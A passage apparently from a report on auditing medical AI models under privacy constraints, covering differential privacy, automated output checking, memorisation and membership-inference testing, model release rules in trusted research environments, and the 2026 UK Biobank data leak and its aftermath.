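With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about 1.65.

The usual method for counts is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number x with probability density (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), which is highest at zero and falls equally on both sides. The scale b equals Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one person can change the true answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so for ε = 0.5 the scale is 2. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/2), which is 5% when t is about 6. The reported count will therefore usually be within 6 of the true count, which hardly matters when the true count is 600, but a true count of 6 could appear as anything from 0 to 12.

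This would have protected the patient over 90. Suppose a reader knew she was in the audit and thought there was a 5% chance that she was a missed case. Seeing both tables with this noise in the missed cases could raise that estimate to at most about 8%.

The protection weakens with each additional result about the same person, because the values of ε add up. Ten tables at ε = 0.5 bring the total to 5, which raises the limit from 1.65 to e^5, or about 148. If the data holder didn't track this total, an evaluator could ask for the same number 100 times and average the noise away. To keep the total for ten tables at 0.5, the data holder has to give each one ε = 0.05, which raises the noise scale to 20 and the margin to about ±60.

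The next table shows how noise in the number of missed cases affects a detection rate when the number of patients with the disease is already public. Sampling error would add further uncertainty.

| Patients with the disease | One table at ε = 0.5 | Ten tables sharing ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | ±0.2 points | ±2 points |
| 300 | ±2 points | ±20 points |
| 60 | ±10 points | ±100 points |

Zaccour and colleagues found in simulated audits that noise does little harm to comparisons of large groups. For a group with 60 cases, even one table is imprecise, and ten tables that share the budget are useless.

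An evaluator can get more accurate results from the same privacy budget by planning. A table that splits patients by ethnicity uses the budget only once, because each person is in only one row. Separate tables by ethnicity, age and sex use it three times. She should decide which comparison matters most and allocate most of the budget to it. She also needs to agree on ε before the data holder sees any results, since a company could otherwise choose a value that adds enough noise to hide an embarrassing gap and claim the noise was needed for privacy.

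### Automated checkers

HBS allows up to 20 working days for checking final results. SACRO's consensus statement says that clearance takes ten days at some facilities, although checking a single result should take minutes.

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is free software that does part of this work. The researcher adds a short prefix to her usual commands, and the software tests each table or regression as she makes it. Preen and colleagues give its default settings. A table needs at least 10 people in each cell, must pass the dominance tests and can't show the highest or lowest value in a group. A regression needs at least 10 more observations than estimated coefficients. Each TRE can change these numbers. The software reports whether a result passed, failed or needs review, and the researcher can remove the risky cells or ask a human checker for an exception.

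An evaluator can use SACRO for a confusion matrix because it supports the standard cross-tabulation command. If SACRO doesn't support an output, she can attach the file, and SACRO flags it for a human checker.

A pass means only that a result met the minimum tests. SACRO checks each result as the researcher produces it but doesn't yet compare tables, so it would pass both tables in the example of the patient over 90. Older programs such as tauArgus can check for differencing, but someone has to describe every table to them first. That is usually too much work for research, where each table is new. It might be worthwhile for a permanent platform like Sweden's, which could produce the same tables for each new version of a product.

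It isn't clear how often SACRO makes mistakes. Preen and colleagues report that their tests run more than 99% of its Python code, but this shows only that the program works as its developers intended, and it could still miss some disclosures. The consensus statement recommends that TREs monitor the error rates of both people and software. DARE UK's *Evaluation of Automated Output Checking and AI Model Risk Assessment* (2023) proposed comparing SACRO with DataSHIELD, a system that replaces human checking with strict automatic rules.

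The effect on staff time is also uncertain. Elizabeth Green, who works on the project, describes trials in which SACRO failed on older versions of statistical software and couldn't interpret one common regression command. Her team was still surveying researchers about turnaround times. The Bennett Institute reports that in OpenSAFELY's manual checks, reviews lasting less than 20 minutes accounted for 40% of checkers' time, while the few lasting 30 to 40 minutes accounted for just over 30%. These figures suggest that if software eliminated all the reviews under 20 minutes but didn't speed up the rest, it would save about 40% of the work.

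Green, Kendal and colleagues suggest using the software to replace one of the two checkers for routine results. That seems reasonable for a single table the evaluator planned in advance, but somebody still has to compare the table with everything already released. *Commercial or industrial use of mental health data for research*, guidelines from a patient and public advisory group, also recommends manual checks even where automatic ones exist.

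### Failures, transcripts and images

Numbers can show that a model often gives dangerous advice, but a reader may not understand the danger without an example. Examples are the hardest results to release, because each one is about a person. *Qualitative Data*, a companion to the guide on statistics, says there are "almost no guidelines" for such material. It lists suggestions from the US Census Bureau, such as removing names, places, dates, photographs and recordings, and publishing quotations only if they contain no unique information.

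These steps may not be enough for a transcript. In Wen and Li's test, masking names usually didn't stop AI from recognising people it had already identified. The right method also depends on what the example is meant to show. Green, Ritchie and colleagues point out in *What are the output disclosure control issues associated with qualitative data?* that if body language matters most in a video, a researcher can remove the words but can't blur the picture. Similarly, an evaluator can crop a photograph of a skin disease to the affected patch, unless the model failed because of something in the background.

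Paraphrase is usually the safest choice. An evaluator could write that the chatbot told several users to stop taking a heart medicine after they mentioned dizziness, and give the number of such cases if it meets the minimum. But readers then have to trust her summary. If she can still run the model, she can invent a patient with a different history and check whether the model makes the same mistake. If it does, she can publish the invented conversation in full as evidence that the failure is real, and use the counts from the private records to show how common it is.

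If the evaluator needs to use an original example, the data holder can ask the patient for consent, since the evaluator normally doesn't know who the patient is. The data holder should review every example, because its staff may recognise local details that an outsider would miss. A nurse might know, for example, that only one patient at the clinic had lost a leg in a mining accident. The reviewer should say which detail is the problem so that the evaluator can change it and keep the rest.

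Evidence that is too sensitive to publish can go into a confidential annex for a regulator. The public report can state how many examples the annex contains and paraphrase what they show, and the regulator can confirm that the paraphrases are fair. It is safest to give the regulator's staff accounts in the TRE, so that the examples never leave it. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a legal basis for sending them. An annex helps only if the regulator has the authority and the staff to act on it, so the evaluator should confirm both before the audit starts.

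### When the data holder refuses

If a hospital used privacy as an excuse to suppress bad news, outsiders couldn't tell, because the evidence would be in the withheld table. Green, Kendal and colleagues found little evidence that checkers favour or discriminate against particular users, but they were writing about research, which rarely evaluates the data holder or its supplier. They also warned that government departments may be sensitive about results and that checkers have reasons to be overcautious.

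In an adversarial audit, an independent TRE is a better choice to check results than the data owner, who may want to hide a failure, or someone the evaluator appoints, who may be too lenient about privacy. The review arrangements in two published systems therefore don't suit such an audit. In the system described in *FAIR by design (TRACE)*, the data owner reviews every result by hand. In the one described in *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)*, the project's chief investigator usually appoints the person who approves releases, although the data custodian sometimes does. If the hospital also wants to see the results, Green, Kendal and colleagues recommend making its review advisory, with a strict time limit.

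The best protection is for the evaluator and the checkers to agree on each table's rows, columns, minimum counts and rounding before the model runs. Any refusal to release a table should then depend only on the numbers in its cells, and the data holder can't decide later that a comparison by ethnicity is too sensitive. Unexpected findings will still need new tables, so the evaluator also needs a way to appeal refusals.

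An appeal could begin with a written reason for the refusal that cites the rule and the cells concerned. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* promises researchers an explanation and, where appropriate, advice on how to change the result. If a safer version doesn't settle the dispute, a trained checker from another TRE can review the original remotely, without taking a copy. The contract should make that checker's decision binding and set a deadline for it, since repeated delays can suppress a result as effectively as a refusal. It should also let the evaluator report that an appeal took place and how it ended.

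Some refusals to release a result will be correct even when the result is important. If the only evidence of a failure concerns two patients in a small town, the public report may have to leave it out. The evaluator should then be free to show the evidence to the regulator and to say publicly that she has done so.

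## Preventing models from retaining the records

If a model has memorised patients' records, those records can leave a trusted research environment (TRE) inside the model, and ordinary output checking won't find them. Data holders therefore need to know when an audit can cause a model to retain records and how to prevent it.

### How records get into a model

Running a model with training switched off does not change its weights. During training, a computer compares the model's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. To make a prediction later, it only reads the weights and combines them with the patient's record. The data holder can confirm that the weights have not changed by comparing hashes of the weights file taken before and after the test.

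However, copies of the records can remain elsewhere. Software may write queries to a log or include them in a crash report. Programs that run language models often cache intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them, and some products save notes from one conversation for the next. The data holder should wipe all of these when the test ends.

Records end up in a model's weights only if someone trains the model on them. The model's owner could do this with queries it has kept, if they reach its servers, as they do when a model is available only through an API. A contract can forbid this, and the evaluator can partly check compliance by planting "canaries", which are invented records that contain something random. For example, she could add 100 invented patients to her queries and toss a coin to give each one a code, A or B. Later she gives the owner's next model each record without its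 code and checks which code the model assigns a higher probability to. A model that never trained on the records has only a 0.2% chance of getting 65 or more codes right. A score near 50 would be weak evidence that the owner complied, because a model can train on a record without retaining it.

The evaluator might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the records, or train a copy of a model whose owner won't cooperate. She could also train a probe to read the model's hidden layers. The audit usually needs only the resulting scores, so these models can stay in the TRE. If she wants to take out a small probe, she can first check it against an existing rule for regressions. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) explain that TREs typically require at least 10 more records than fitted parameters,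 and that a checker can count a neural network's weights in the same way. A simple probe that reads a layer of 4,096 values has 4,097 parameters, so it would need at least 4,107 records.

Sometimes the model under test was already trained on registry data, as Foresight was. The audit then adds nothing to the weights, but it could expose what they contain, for instance if the evaluator publishes text the model generated. Output checkers should treat such text as if it came from a patient's file.

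### Telling whether a record was used

Memorisation can look like ordinary learning. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not do so in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's training record mentioned tuberculosis.

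Membership inference is the narrower task of determining whether a particular record was in the training data. Confirming this can be harmful in itself. If a model was trained only on records of people with HIV, anyone who confirms that a man's record was used learns his diagnosis. If the training data was a register covering the whole country, the same confirmation reveals almost nothing.

The standard test uses the model's loss on the record, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts it. The tester trains many "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without, and notes each one's loss on it. She then calculates the likelihood ratio for the loss of the model under test:

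Λ = p(loss | record in the training data) / p(loss | record not in the training data)

If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the test labels the record a member. Suppose that shadow models trained with a patient's record have an average loss of 0.5 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and those trained without it average 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both sets of losses follow a bell curve and the real model's loss is 0.4, then Λ is about 20, meaning that this loss is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on her record as if it didn't.

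Suppose someone tests whether each of 100,000 people was in a model's training data, using a test that flags 2% of those who were and 0.1% of those who were not. The probability that a flagged person was in the training data depends on how many of the 100,000 were. It is about 95% if half were, and lower if fewer were.

| | 1,000 were in training | 50,000 were in training |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 20 | 1,000 |
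| Non-members flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Flags that are right | 17% | 95% |

Published results usually resemble the right-hand column. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) gives the standard definition of membership inference, a game in which a random bit decides whether a record comes from the training data or from outside it. Half the candidate records are therefore members of the training data, which is rarely true in practice.

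In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that this and other unrealistic conditions have exaggerated the danger. They reviewed 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. When they assumed that a tenth of the candidate records were in the training data, only 16 combinations were right about at least 95% of the records they flagged as members. Many attacks also targeted models that had overfitted, which means they did much better on their training data than on new data. No attack was both reliable and practical to run against a model good enough for real use.

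Their criticism of the experiments is persuasive, but the 95% standard is too strict a measure of harm. An employer might reject a job applicant on much weaker evidence that she was in a study of drug users. The attacker may also start with a better guess than one in ten, for example if he knows she attended the clinic that supplied the data. A model that writes out parts of a patient's file also does harm, whether or not anyone runs a membership test.

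### Recent measurements

The newest study of a health-record model found only weak memorisation. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained small models (49.5 million parameters) on the coded hospital histories of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, an American research dataset. Like Foresight, the models predict a patient's next medical event.

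For one model, the team added a random A or B to the end of every patient's history. Medical knowledge can't help predict a random label, so any success on training patients must come from memorisation. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recovery scores 1, the model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.500 for others. The team also deliberately overfitted a model on 1,000 patients. It scored 1.000 on them, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

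The team also ran two tests for memorisation of real medical facts. In the first, it gave a model up to 400 items of a patient's history and had it predict the next 100. The model did slightly better on patients from its training data, by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points at most. In the second, the team used 300 training patients and 300 others, all diagnosed with depression, and gave the model just enough of each history to single out the patient. The best version of the model predicted depression in 16.4% of its continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so it showed no sign of recalling the diagnosis. Stibbe and colleagues caution that they may have missed some memorisation because the prompts were short.

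The comparison with people outside the training data matters because a model that has learned medicine well might correctly predict sensitive diagnoses even for patients whose records it never saw. Tonekaboni and colleagues had tested another model trained on MIMIC-IV by removing the codes directly related to sensitive diagnoses from the prompt and checking whether the model still predicted those diagnoses. Given only a patient's age, it never predicted one in more than 30% of its attempts. Given the first 50 codes, it exceeded 30% for 202 patients in the mental health category, and 72% of these predictions were correct.

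Tonekaboni and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by changing the patient's age in the prompt, reasoning that if a small change made the prediction disappear, the model had probably memorised that person. This is weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide, because the risk of many conditions varies with age. Their other results are consistent with the newer study. Classifiers used to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal representations did no better than guessing, and a membership test on 10,000 records found no significant difference between training patients and others.

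Language models trained on clinical notes have done much worse. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information from those records. The team read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive information, such as family relationships and treatment details. Depending on the test, 2 to 30% of outputs repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the original.

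Not all of this would identify someone. Protected health information legally includes dates as well as names, and some of the repeated passages may be standard hospital phrases. But these results are far more worrying than those from the coded histories. The Yale models had about 800,000 parameters per training record, compared with about 220 per patient in Stibbe and colleagues' model. They also learned from free text, which contains more distinctive details. Li and colleagues found that memorisation increased with model size and prompt length, so the reassuring result from a small model may not hold for larger ones.

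Removing duplicate records does not fully prevent memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that the usual methods leave in near-copies of passages, which are common in real training data and can each contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. This could matter for hospital notes, because doctors often copy a note from one visit to the next and change a few words. A patient with a long illness could therefore be more exposed than one with a single visit.

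Models that generate medical images can also memorise their training data. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) found that smaller models and larger datasets reduced memorisation, and that training for too long could increase it. An evaluator who fine-tunes a large model on a few hundred scans would combine two of the conditions that increase memorisation.

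### How TREs judge a model for release

GRAIMATTER, a British project, studied how TREs should check models that researchers want to take out. Its main report, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), explains why reading the model is not enough. A person can check a single decision tree, which sorts patients into groups through a series of questions, by confirming that no final group contains just one patient. But many models combine hundreds of trees, and a patient may be alone in the overlap between groups from different trees. Others, such as nearest-neighbour models, make predictions by comparing new patients with stored ones, so the model file contains actual records.

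The project recommended that researchers and the TRE discuss these risks at the application stage. The TRE should set aside some data that the researchers never see. When the researchers ask to take the model out, TRE staff can check that it performs as expected on the set-aside data, that its file is much smaller than the training data, and that the training code doesn't hide records in the model. The staff then simulate attacks and compare the results for patients in the training data with those for patients in the set-aside data.

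An evaluator who wants to test an existing model for memorisation also needs a group of patients whose records were used in training and a group whose records were not. If the developer used every record up to 2024, the only patients left may be those from 2025. The test might then detect changes in drugs or coding between the years instead of whether a record was used in training. A data holder that expects audits should therefore set aside a random group of patients before anyone trains a model.

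SACRO-ML, a companion to the SACRO software for checking tables, automates much of this work. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. Before training, SACRO-ML warns researchers about risky settings. For example, one common program by default allows a decision tree to create groups of one patient. After training, SACRO-ML runs the likelihood-ratio test and a harsher membership test, which gives the attacker the model's outputs for the actual training and test records. Few real attackers would have these outputs, so the result is meant as a worst case.

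Another test in SACRO-ML removes one fact from a record, tries every possible value and checks whether the model's confidence reveals the right one. Suppose this reveals smoking status for 6% of training patients and 4% of other patients. The ratio is 1.5, and a ratio above 1 suggests that the model is leaking facts about its training patients, not just applying general patterns.

The University of Dundee's TRE uses this work. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, researchers fill in a form about their plans, and an expert with full access to the model's parameters later attacks it. The TRE bases its decision on the worst-case results and can refuse to release the model. It treats even a transfer between two projects inside the TRE as an export followed by an import.

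These methods suit some models better than others. The SACRO-ML attacks test models that predict a category, but a language model can leak a record by writing it out. GRAIMATTER also excluded models trained elsewhere and then adapted inside a TRE. The Yale models were trained this way, as is any commercial language model that an evaluator fine-tunes on clinic notes.

RELEASE-AI, which Crespi-Boixader and colleagues published in July 2026, covers a whole project in six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. It assigns each of its 28 statements to a responsible party, such as the researcher or the TRE operator, and marks it as something they must, should or could do. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A publicly downloadable model trained on psychiatric notes would presumably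 need much stricter checks than one trained on routine blood tests and used by a single hospital.

An earlier poster on the framework, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), explains how to choose the checks. Staff first sort a model into one of a few groups, based on what it produces. If the model stores records, the researchers must either anonymise the training data or limit access to trusted users through a controlled query system. For other groups, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks. That takes expertise many TREs lack, and *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking models as "very much a specialist activity".

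### What the remedies cost

The strictest remedy, a ban on taking models out, mainly affects researchers who develop them. Smith and colleagues point out that other scientists can't reproduce a result if the model can't be taken out.

| Remedy | Cost in accuracy | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model in the TRE | None | Outsiders need access to the TRE to check or use it |
| Let outsiders only send queries | None | Someone has to run and protect the service |
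| Train with differential privacy | Some, depending on the task and ε | The evaluator has to test the private version |
| Delete the model after the audit | None | Nobody can repeat the test on the same copy |
| Retrain without one person's record | Usually negligible | The owner has to pay for training again |

Query-only access is often a good compromise. In *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues recommend that TREs host models and let approved users query them. They report that 82% of participants in a small public workshop were happy for researchers to train AI on their data inside a TRE, compared with 12% outside one. According to *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025), Dementias Platform UK has since developed such hosting for its own TRE.

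Query-only access stops attackers from inspecting a model's weights, but they can still use its answers to test whether a particular record was in the training data. DARE UK therefore recommends limiting who can send queries and how many, and having an outside party test whether the limits work. A secure web service enforces these limits better than software installed on the user's computer, which is easier to tamper with.

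For a model that leaves the TRE, differential privacy gives a guarantee that no other remedy in the table offers. During training, the software limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise. A membership test can then flag a person who was in the training data at most e^ε times as often as it would if she had been left out, apart from a small failure probability that most methods allow. The test in the worked example had a ratio of 20, which ε = 3 would just permit. At ε = 1 the ratio could not exceed about 2.7, so with 1,000 members among 100,000 candidates, fewer than 3% of the people flagged would be members.

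The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn rare patterns. Jebreel and colleagues argue that even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences in healthcare, particularly for rare diseases. In a screening programme with 10,000 cases a year, lowering the detection rate by one percentage point means 100 more missed cases. If the owner adds differential privacy after an audit, the evaluator has to test the new model because its error rates may have changed, perhaps most for small groups.

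Developers can sometimes reduce the risk without losing accuracy. Preen and Smith tested many combinations of settings for tree-based models and found no correlation between a model's accuracy and its vulnerability to membership inference. The riskiest settings were also similar across datasets. Developers can therefore rule those settings out before training and consider differential privacy only if the remaining risk is too high.

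An evaluator can easily delete its own copy of a model, but removing a person's record from a model is difficult. Deleting the record from the database leaves the model's weights unchanged, and further training may not remove what the model has memorised. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the content models had memorised from medical texts remained after fine-tuning on new tasks. The reliable method is to retrain the model from the start without the record, which can be very expensive for a large model.

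### What a passed test establishes

The data holder knows that a model is unsafe to release if an attack on it succeeds, but a failed attack means only that this attack did not work on this version of the model. Preen and Smith make the same distinction about their quick checks of a tree-based model's structure. Most of the models the checks flagged were vulnerable, but the checks missed some vulnerable models.

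The choice of attack can make a model look safer than it is. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the standard attack with shadow models substantially underestimates leakage, and acknowledges that its own results may therefore understate leakage. Developers also can't rely on the absence of measurable overfitting, because a model without it can still reveal who was in its training data, as *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) notes.

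An average can also hide a few badly exposed people. If the model that Stibbe and colleagues trained had perfectly memorised the random labels of 1% of its patients, or nearly 2,300 people, and nothing about the rest, it would have scored only about 0.51, less than the 0.549 they measured. They therefore also counted how often the model strongly favoured the right label, and found few such cases. Any report on a model should include a similar count and a check that the test can detect a model known to have memorised its data.

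A passed test also becomes outdated as attacks improve. If a new attack works on a model hosted in a TRE, the TRE can shut off access, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

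## What the registries' record shows

Downloaded records are as hard to take back as downloaded models. For 12 years, UK Biobank let researchers download data on its half a million volunteers, and it has spent much of 2026 dealing with the consequences. It vetted the researchers, removed names, signed contracts with institutions and built a secure platform. An AI audit would rely on the same protections, so it matters how they failed.

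### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012. Researchers whose projects it approved downloaded de-identified records. Their institution signed a contract to keep the records secure, not share them, and delete them when the project ended, usually after three years. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received records this way, according to the June 2026 report of UK Biobank's Oversight Committee.

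In 2021 UK Biobank launched the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where researchers could work on the data without downloading it. It did so mainly because few institutions could have stored half a million genome sequences. Researchers could still download most other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default. It then blocked downloads of its own data files. Researchers could still download files they had created, because they needed to take out their results. A rule forbade them to put participants' records in those files, but nobody checked whether they obeyed it.

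This gap was known by 2025, when UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed to keep GP records off the platform until it had output checks. Diagnoses and other health data stayed available without them. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that UK Biobank claimed to run a TRE "seemingly without output checking".

UK Biobank had put off the checks because nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and it estimates that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. It decided to wait for software that could do most of the checking. If each checker cost £50,000 a year, the bill would be £4 million, or about £800 per active researcher. That is a lot for a charity, but much less than the £25,000 per project that users pay at OpenSAFELY, where two people check every result.

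### Three listings on a marketplace

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most listings offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

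One seller claimed to have records on all 500,000 participants, including their diagnosis codes. UK Biobank's staff posed as a buyer, got screenshots and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. According to the project's lead researcher, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had exported data in much the same way, and UK Biobank's contractor obtained part of that dataset through the listing.

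The remaining listing was still unexplained in June. Its screenshot showed participant codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller came from a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai.

UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data before exporting it. The platform would have blocked an original file, but it treated an altered copy as the researcher's own results and let it out.

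UK Biobank could trace the listings because it gives each project its own set of participant codes, so staff can tell from a few codes in a screenshot which project the data came from. But when a second informant sent in a sample that allegedly came from a Chinese training company, staff could not conclusively link it to any project.

Some press reports, such as The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*, overstated what was on offer. The committee found only tables of data, and researchers have never been able to download the whole genome sequences. The tables were still sensitive, though. A minister told the House of Commons that the data could include month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and measures from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). In the Guardian's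 test, month and year of birth and details of one operation had been enough to find a volunteer's record.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. This reassurance deserves more caution than the committee's criticisms, because the committee had no obvious reason to exaggerate UK Biobank's failings. The committee relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts, which it had little chance to verify. All five members already sat on UK Biobank committees, and the secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, one of the executives the committee interviewed. The committee did, however, appoint an independent risk expert.

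### Records in published code

In an earlier series of leaks, researchers exposed participants' records without any dishonesty. Scientific journals increasingly want researchers to publish their analysis code, usually on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and some researchers uploaded the records along with the code. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. One exposed dataset contained hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants.

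The number of notices can differ from the number of leaks, because one notice can cover several files and some leaks may have gone unnoticed. Removal comes too late if someone has already copied the file. The committee lists Software Heritage, an archive of published code, among the places where data has turned up.

UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, daily automated scans and sanctions. It suspended a major American university because one researcher there was careless with the data. These measures may reduce mistakes, but they don't remove the cause, which is that researchers have copies of the records on their own machines.

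Removing the downloaded copies is slow. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the platform became the default, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it, although their contracts have ended. Another 200 or so have exemptions that let them keep downloading. In April 2026 about 1,200 unfinished projects still held downloaded data, and the last of these should end by April 2027. Even then, no one can verify that an institution deleted its data without inspecting its computers.

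### Closure and a slow reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request. It stopped analyses that were running and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May.

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank accepted all of them. Four would directly change how outsiders use the data: checking everything that leaves the platform, removing downloaded copies and auditing a sample of the deletions, reviewing how researchers get access, and setting up a dedicated security team. The other five are faster reports to the board, a way to contact all participants on the same day, an external security review, research on re-identification, and a reassessment of how much risk the board will accept.

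The new plan was to reopen in stages from September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that at first they would not be able to download any results. Later in the year, staff would check a limited number of results by hand, and by early 2027 software would take over much of the work. The committee's timetable has the software finished a little later, between April and June 2027. According to its tender notice, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner*, UK Biobank also plans to replace the whole platform in 2028, so it will soon have to fit the checks to a new system.

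UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists the conditions for reopening the platform. Outside experts have to confirm that it is secure, and the public bodies that supply health records have to be satisfied too. Institutions must be up to date with training, annual reports and deletions. New controls will stop uploads from untrusted sources, which could make it harder for an evaluator to bring in a company's model.

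In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they would regain access. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security firm had found the platform met the requirements, but the government and health data bodies had yet to give approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The latest sign of progress is the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a 16 December event, which describes the dataset as "reopening" in stages and says the event will include a discussion of what researchers can take out.

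The output check will be new, but the platform had already been the default for well over a year when the listings came to light, and people had used it to export the data. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre nevertheless called the move to the platform, with no downloads of participants' records, "the most important change".

Such a check should stop most bulk exports, but the committee goes too far in saying that it should make a repeat of the incident impossible. Someone with a borrowed account could still photograph the screen, and software might fail to recognise records that a user has deliberately disguised. The check will also need to cover trained models, since the committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them.

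### The failures under the Five Safes

UK Biobank had based its access rules on the Five Safes, and something went wrong under each of them.

| | UK Biobank's protection | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | It approved only health research in the public interest | People offered data from approved projects for sale |
| Safe people | It vetted every registered researcher | Unregistered people used researchers' accounts |
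| Safe data | It removed names and made some details less precise | A reporter could still find a cooperating volunteer's record |
| Safe settings | It relied on contracts and later a platform | Copies stayed on researchers' machines, and some ended up in public code |
| Safe outputs | It reviewed publications | Nobody checked the files that researchers took out |

The last row matters most, because a check on outgoing files could have stopped a dishonest user from removing the data. Reviewing publications was no substitute, since a paper appears long after the data has left and someone who sells records has no reason to write one. UK Biobank needed strict settings and outputs to compensate for releasing very detailed data, but it had neither for most of its history.

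Approval of projects was also broad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) explains that an ethics committee approves UK Biobank as a whole, and UK Biobank then decides on each project. The committee's approval was due for review in April 2026, the month of the listings, but UK Biobank had requested and received a six-month extension. The authority was investigating whether there had been a serious breach of the approval.

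After access began, UK Biobank relied largely on institutions to report on themselves. Each filed an annual report confirming that it followed the contract and that everyone with access was registered. A postgraduate who borrows a colleague's password will not appear in such a report. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight has to continue after approval, and the borrowed accounts support this. UK Biobank introduced multi-factor login after the platform's supplier alerted it to suspicious activity. This makes a stolen password less useful, but it can't stop a researcher from approving a colleague's login.

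In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published new guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*. It focuses on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank already used that framework, so the guidance will probably achieve little unless somebody independent tests whether data holders do what they claim. A month before the listings, medConfidential had complained that nobody had done this for UK Biobank.

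### Why few known breaches prove little

UK Biobank's committee puts the rate of re-identification without a participant's cooperation at less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. That figure includes only known cases, and the listings show how easily a breach can go unnoticed.

UK Biobank paid a contractor to watch the internet and the dark web for its data, and the platform's supplier watched for unusual downloads. Neither alerted UK Biobank to the listings. The independent risk expert concluded that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might never have known about them. Staff have since begun reviewing access logs, but these go back only to mid-2024 and may be incomplete.

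A data holder also finds more breaches when it looks harder for them. UK Biobank scans public code for its data every day, which is one reason there are takedown notices to count. A registry that never looked would know of fewer breaches but could be less safe.

OpenSAFELY has also had too few projects for even a clean record to show that it is safer than UK Biobank. UK Biobank traced the three listings to four projects out of more than 4,000, or roughly 1 in 1,000. If OpenSAFELY carried the same risk, the chance of no misuse in its 200 or so projects would be 0.999^200, or about 82%. A registry would need about 3,000 projects without a breach to establish with 95% confidence that its rate was below 1 in 1,000. If half of all breaches went undetected, it would need about 6,000.

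Past users may also be a poor guide to future ones. Most registry users are researchers whose careers depend on keeping their access, so they have a strong reason to follow the rules. Sanctions are less of a deterrent to people with weaker ties to research, such as temporary employees. UK Biobank banned whole hospitals, which punished many researchers who did nothing wrong and may have hardly affected the person who exported the data.

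An audit also involves a company that could lose sales if its model does badly. The company might try to learn the test answers, influence which results are released, or discredit the evaluator by accusing her of a privacy breach. Registries have little experience of this because ordinary medical studies examine diseases rather than a company's product.

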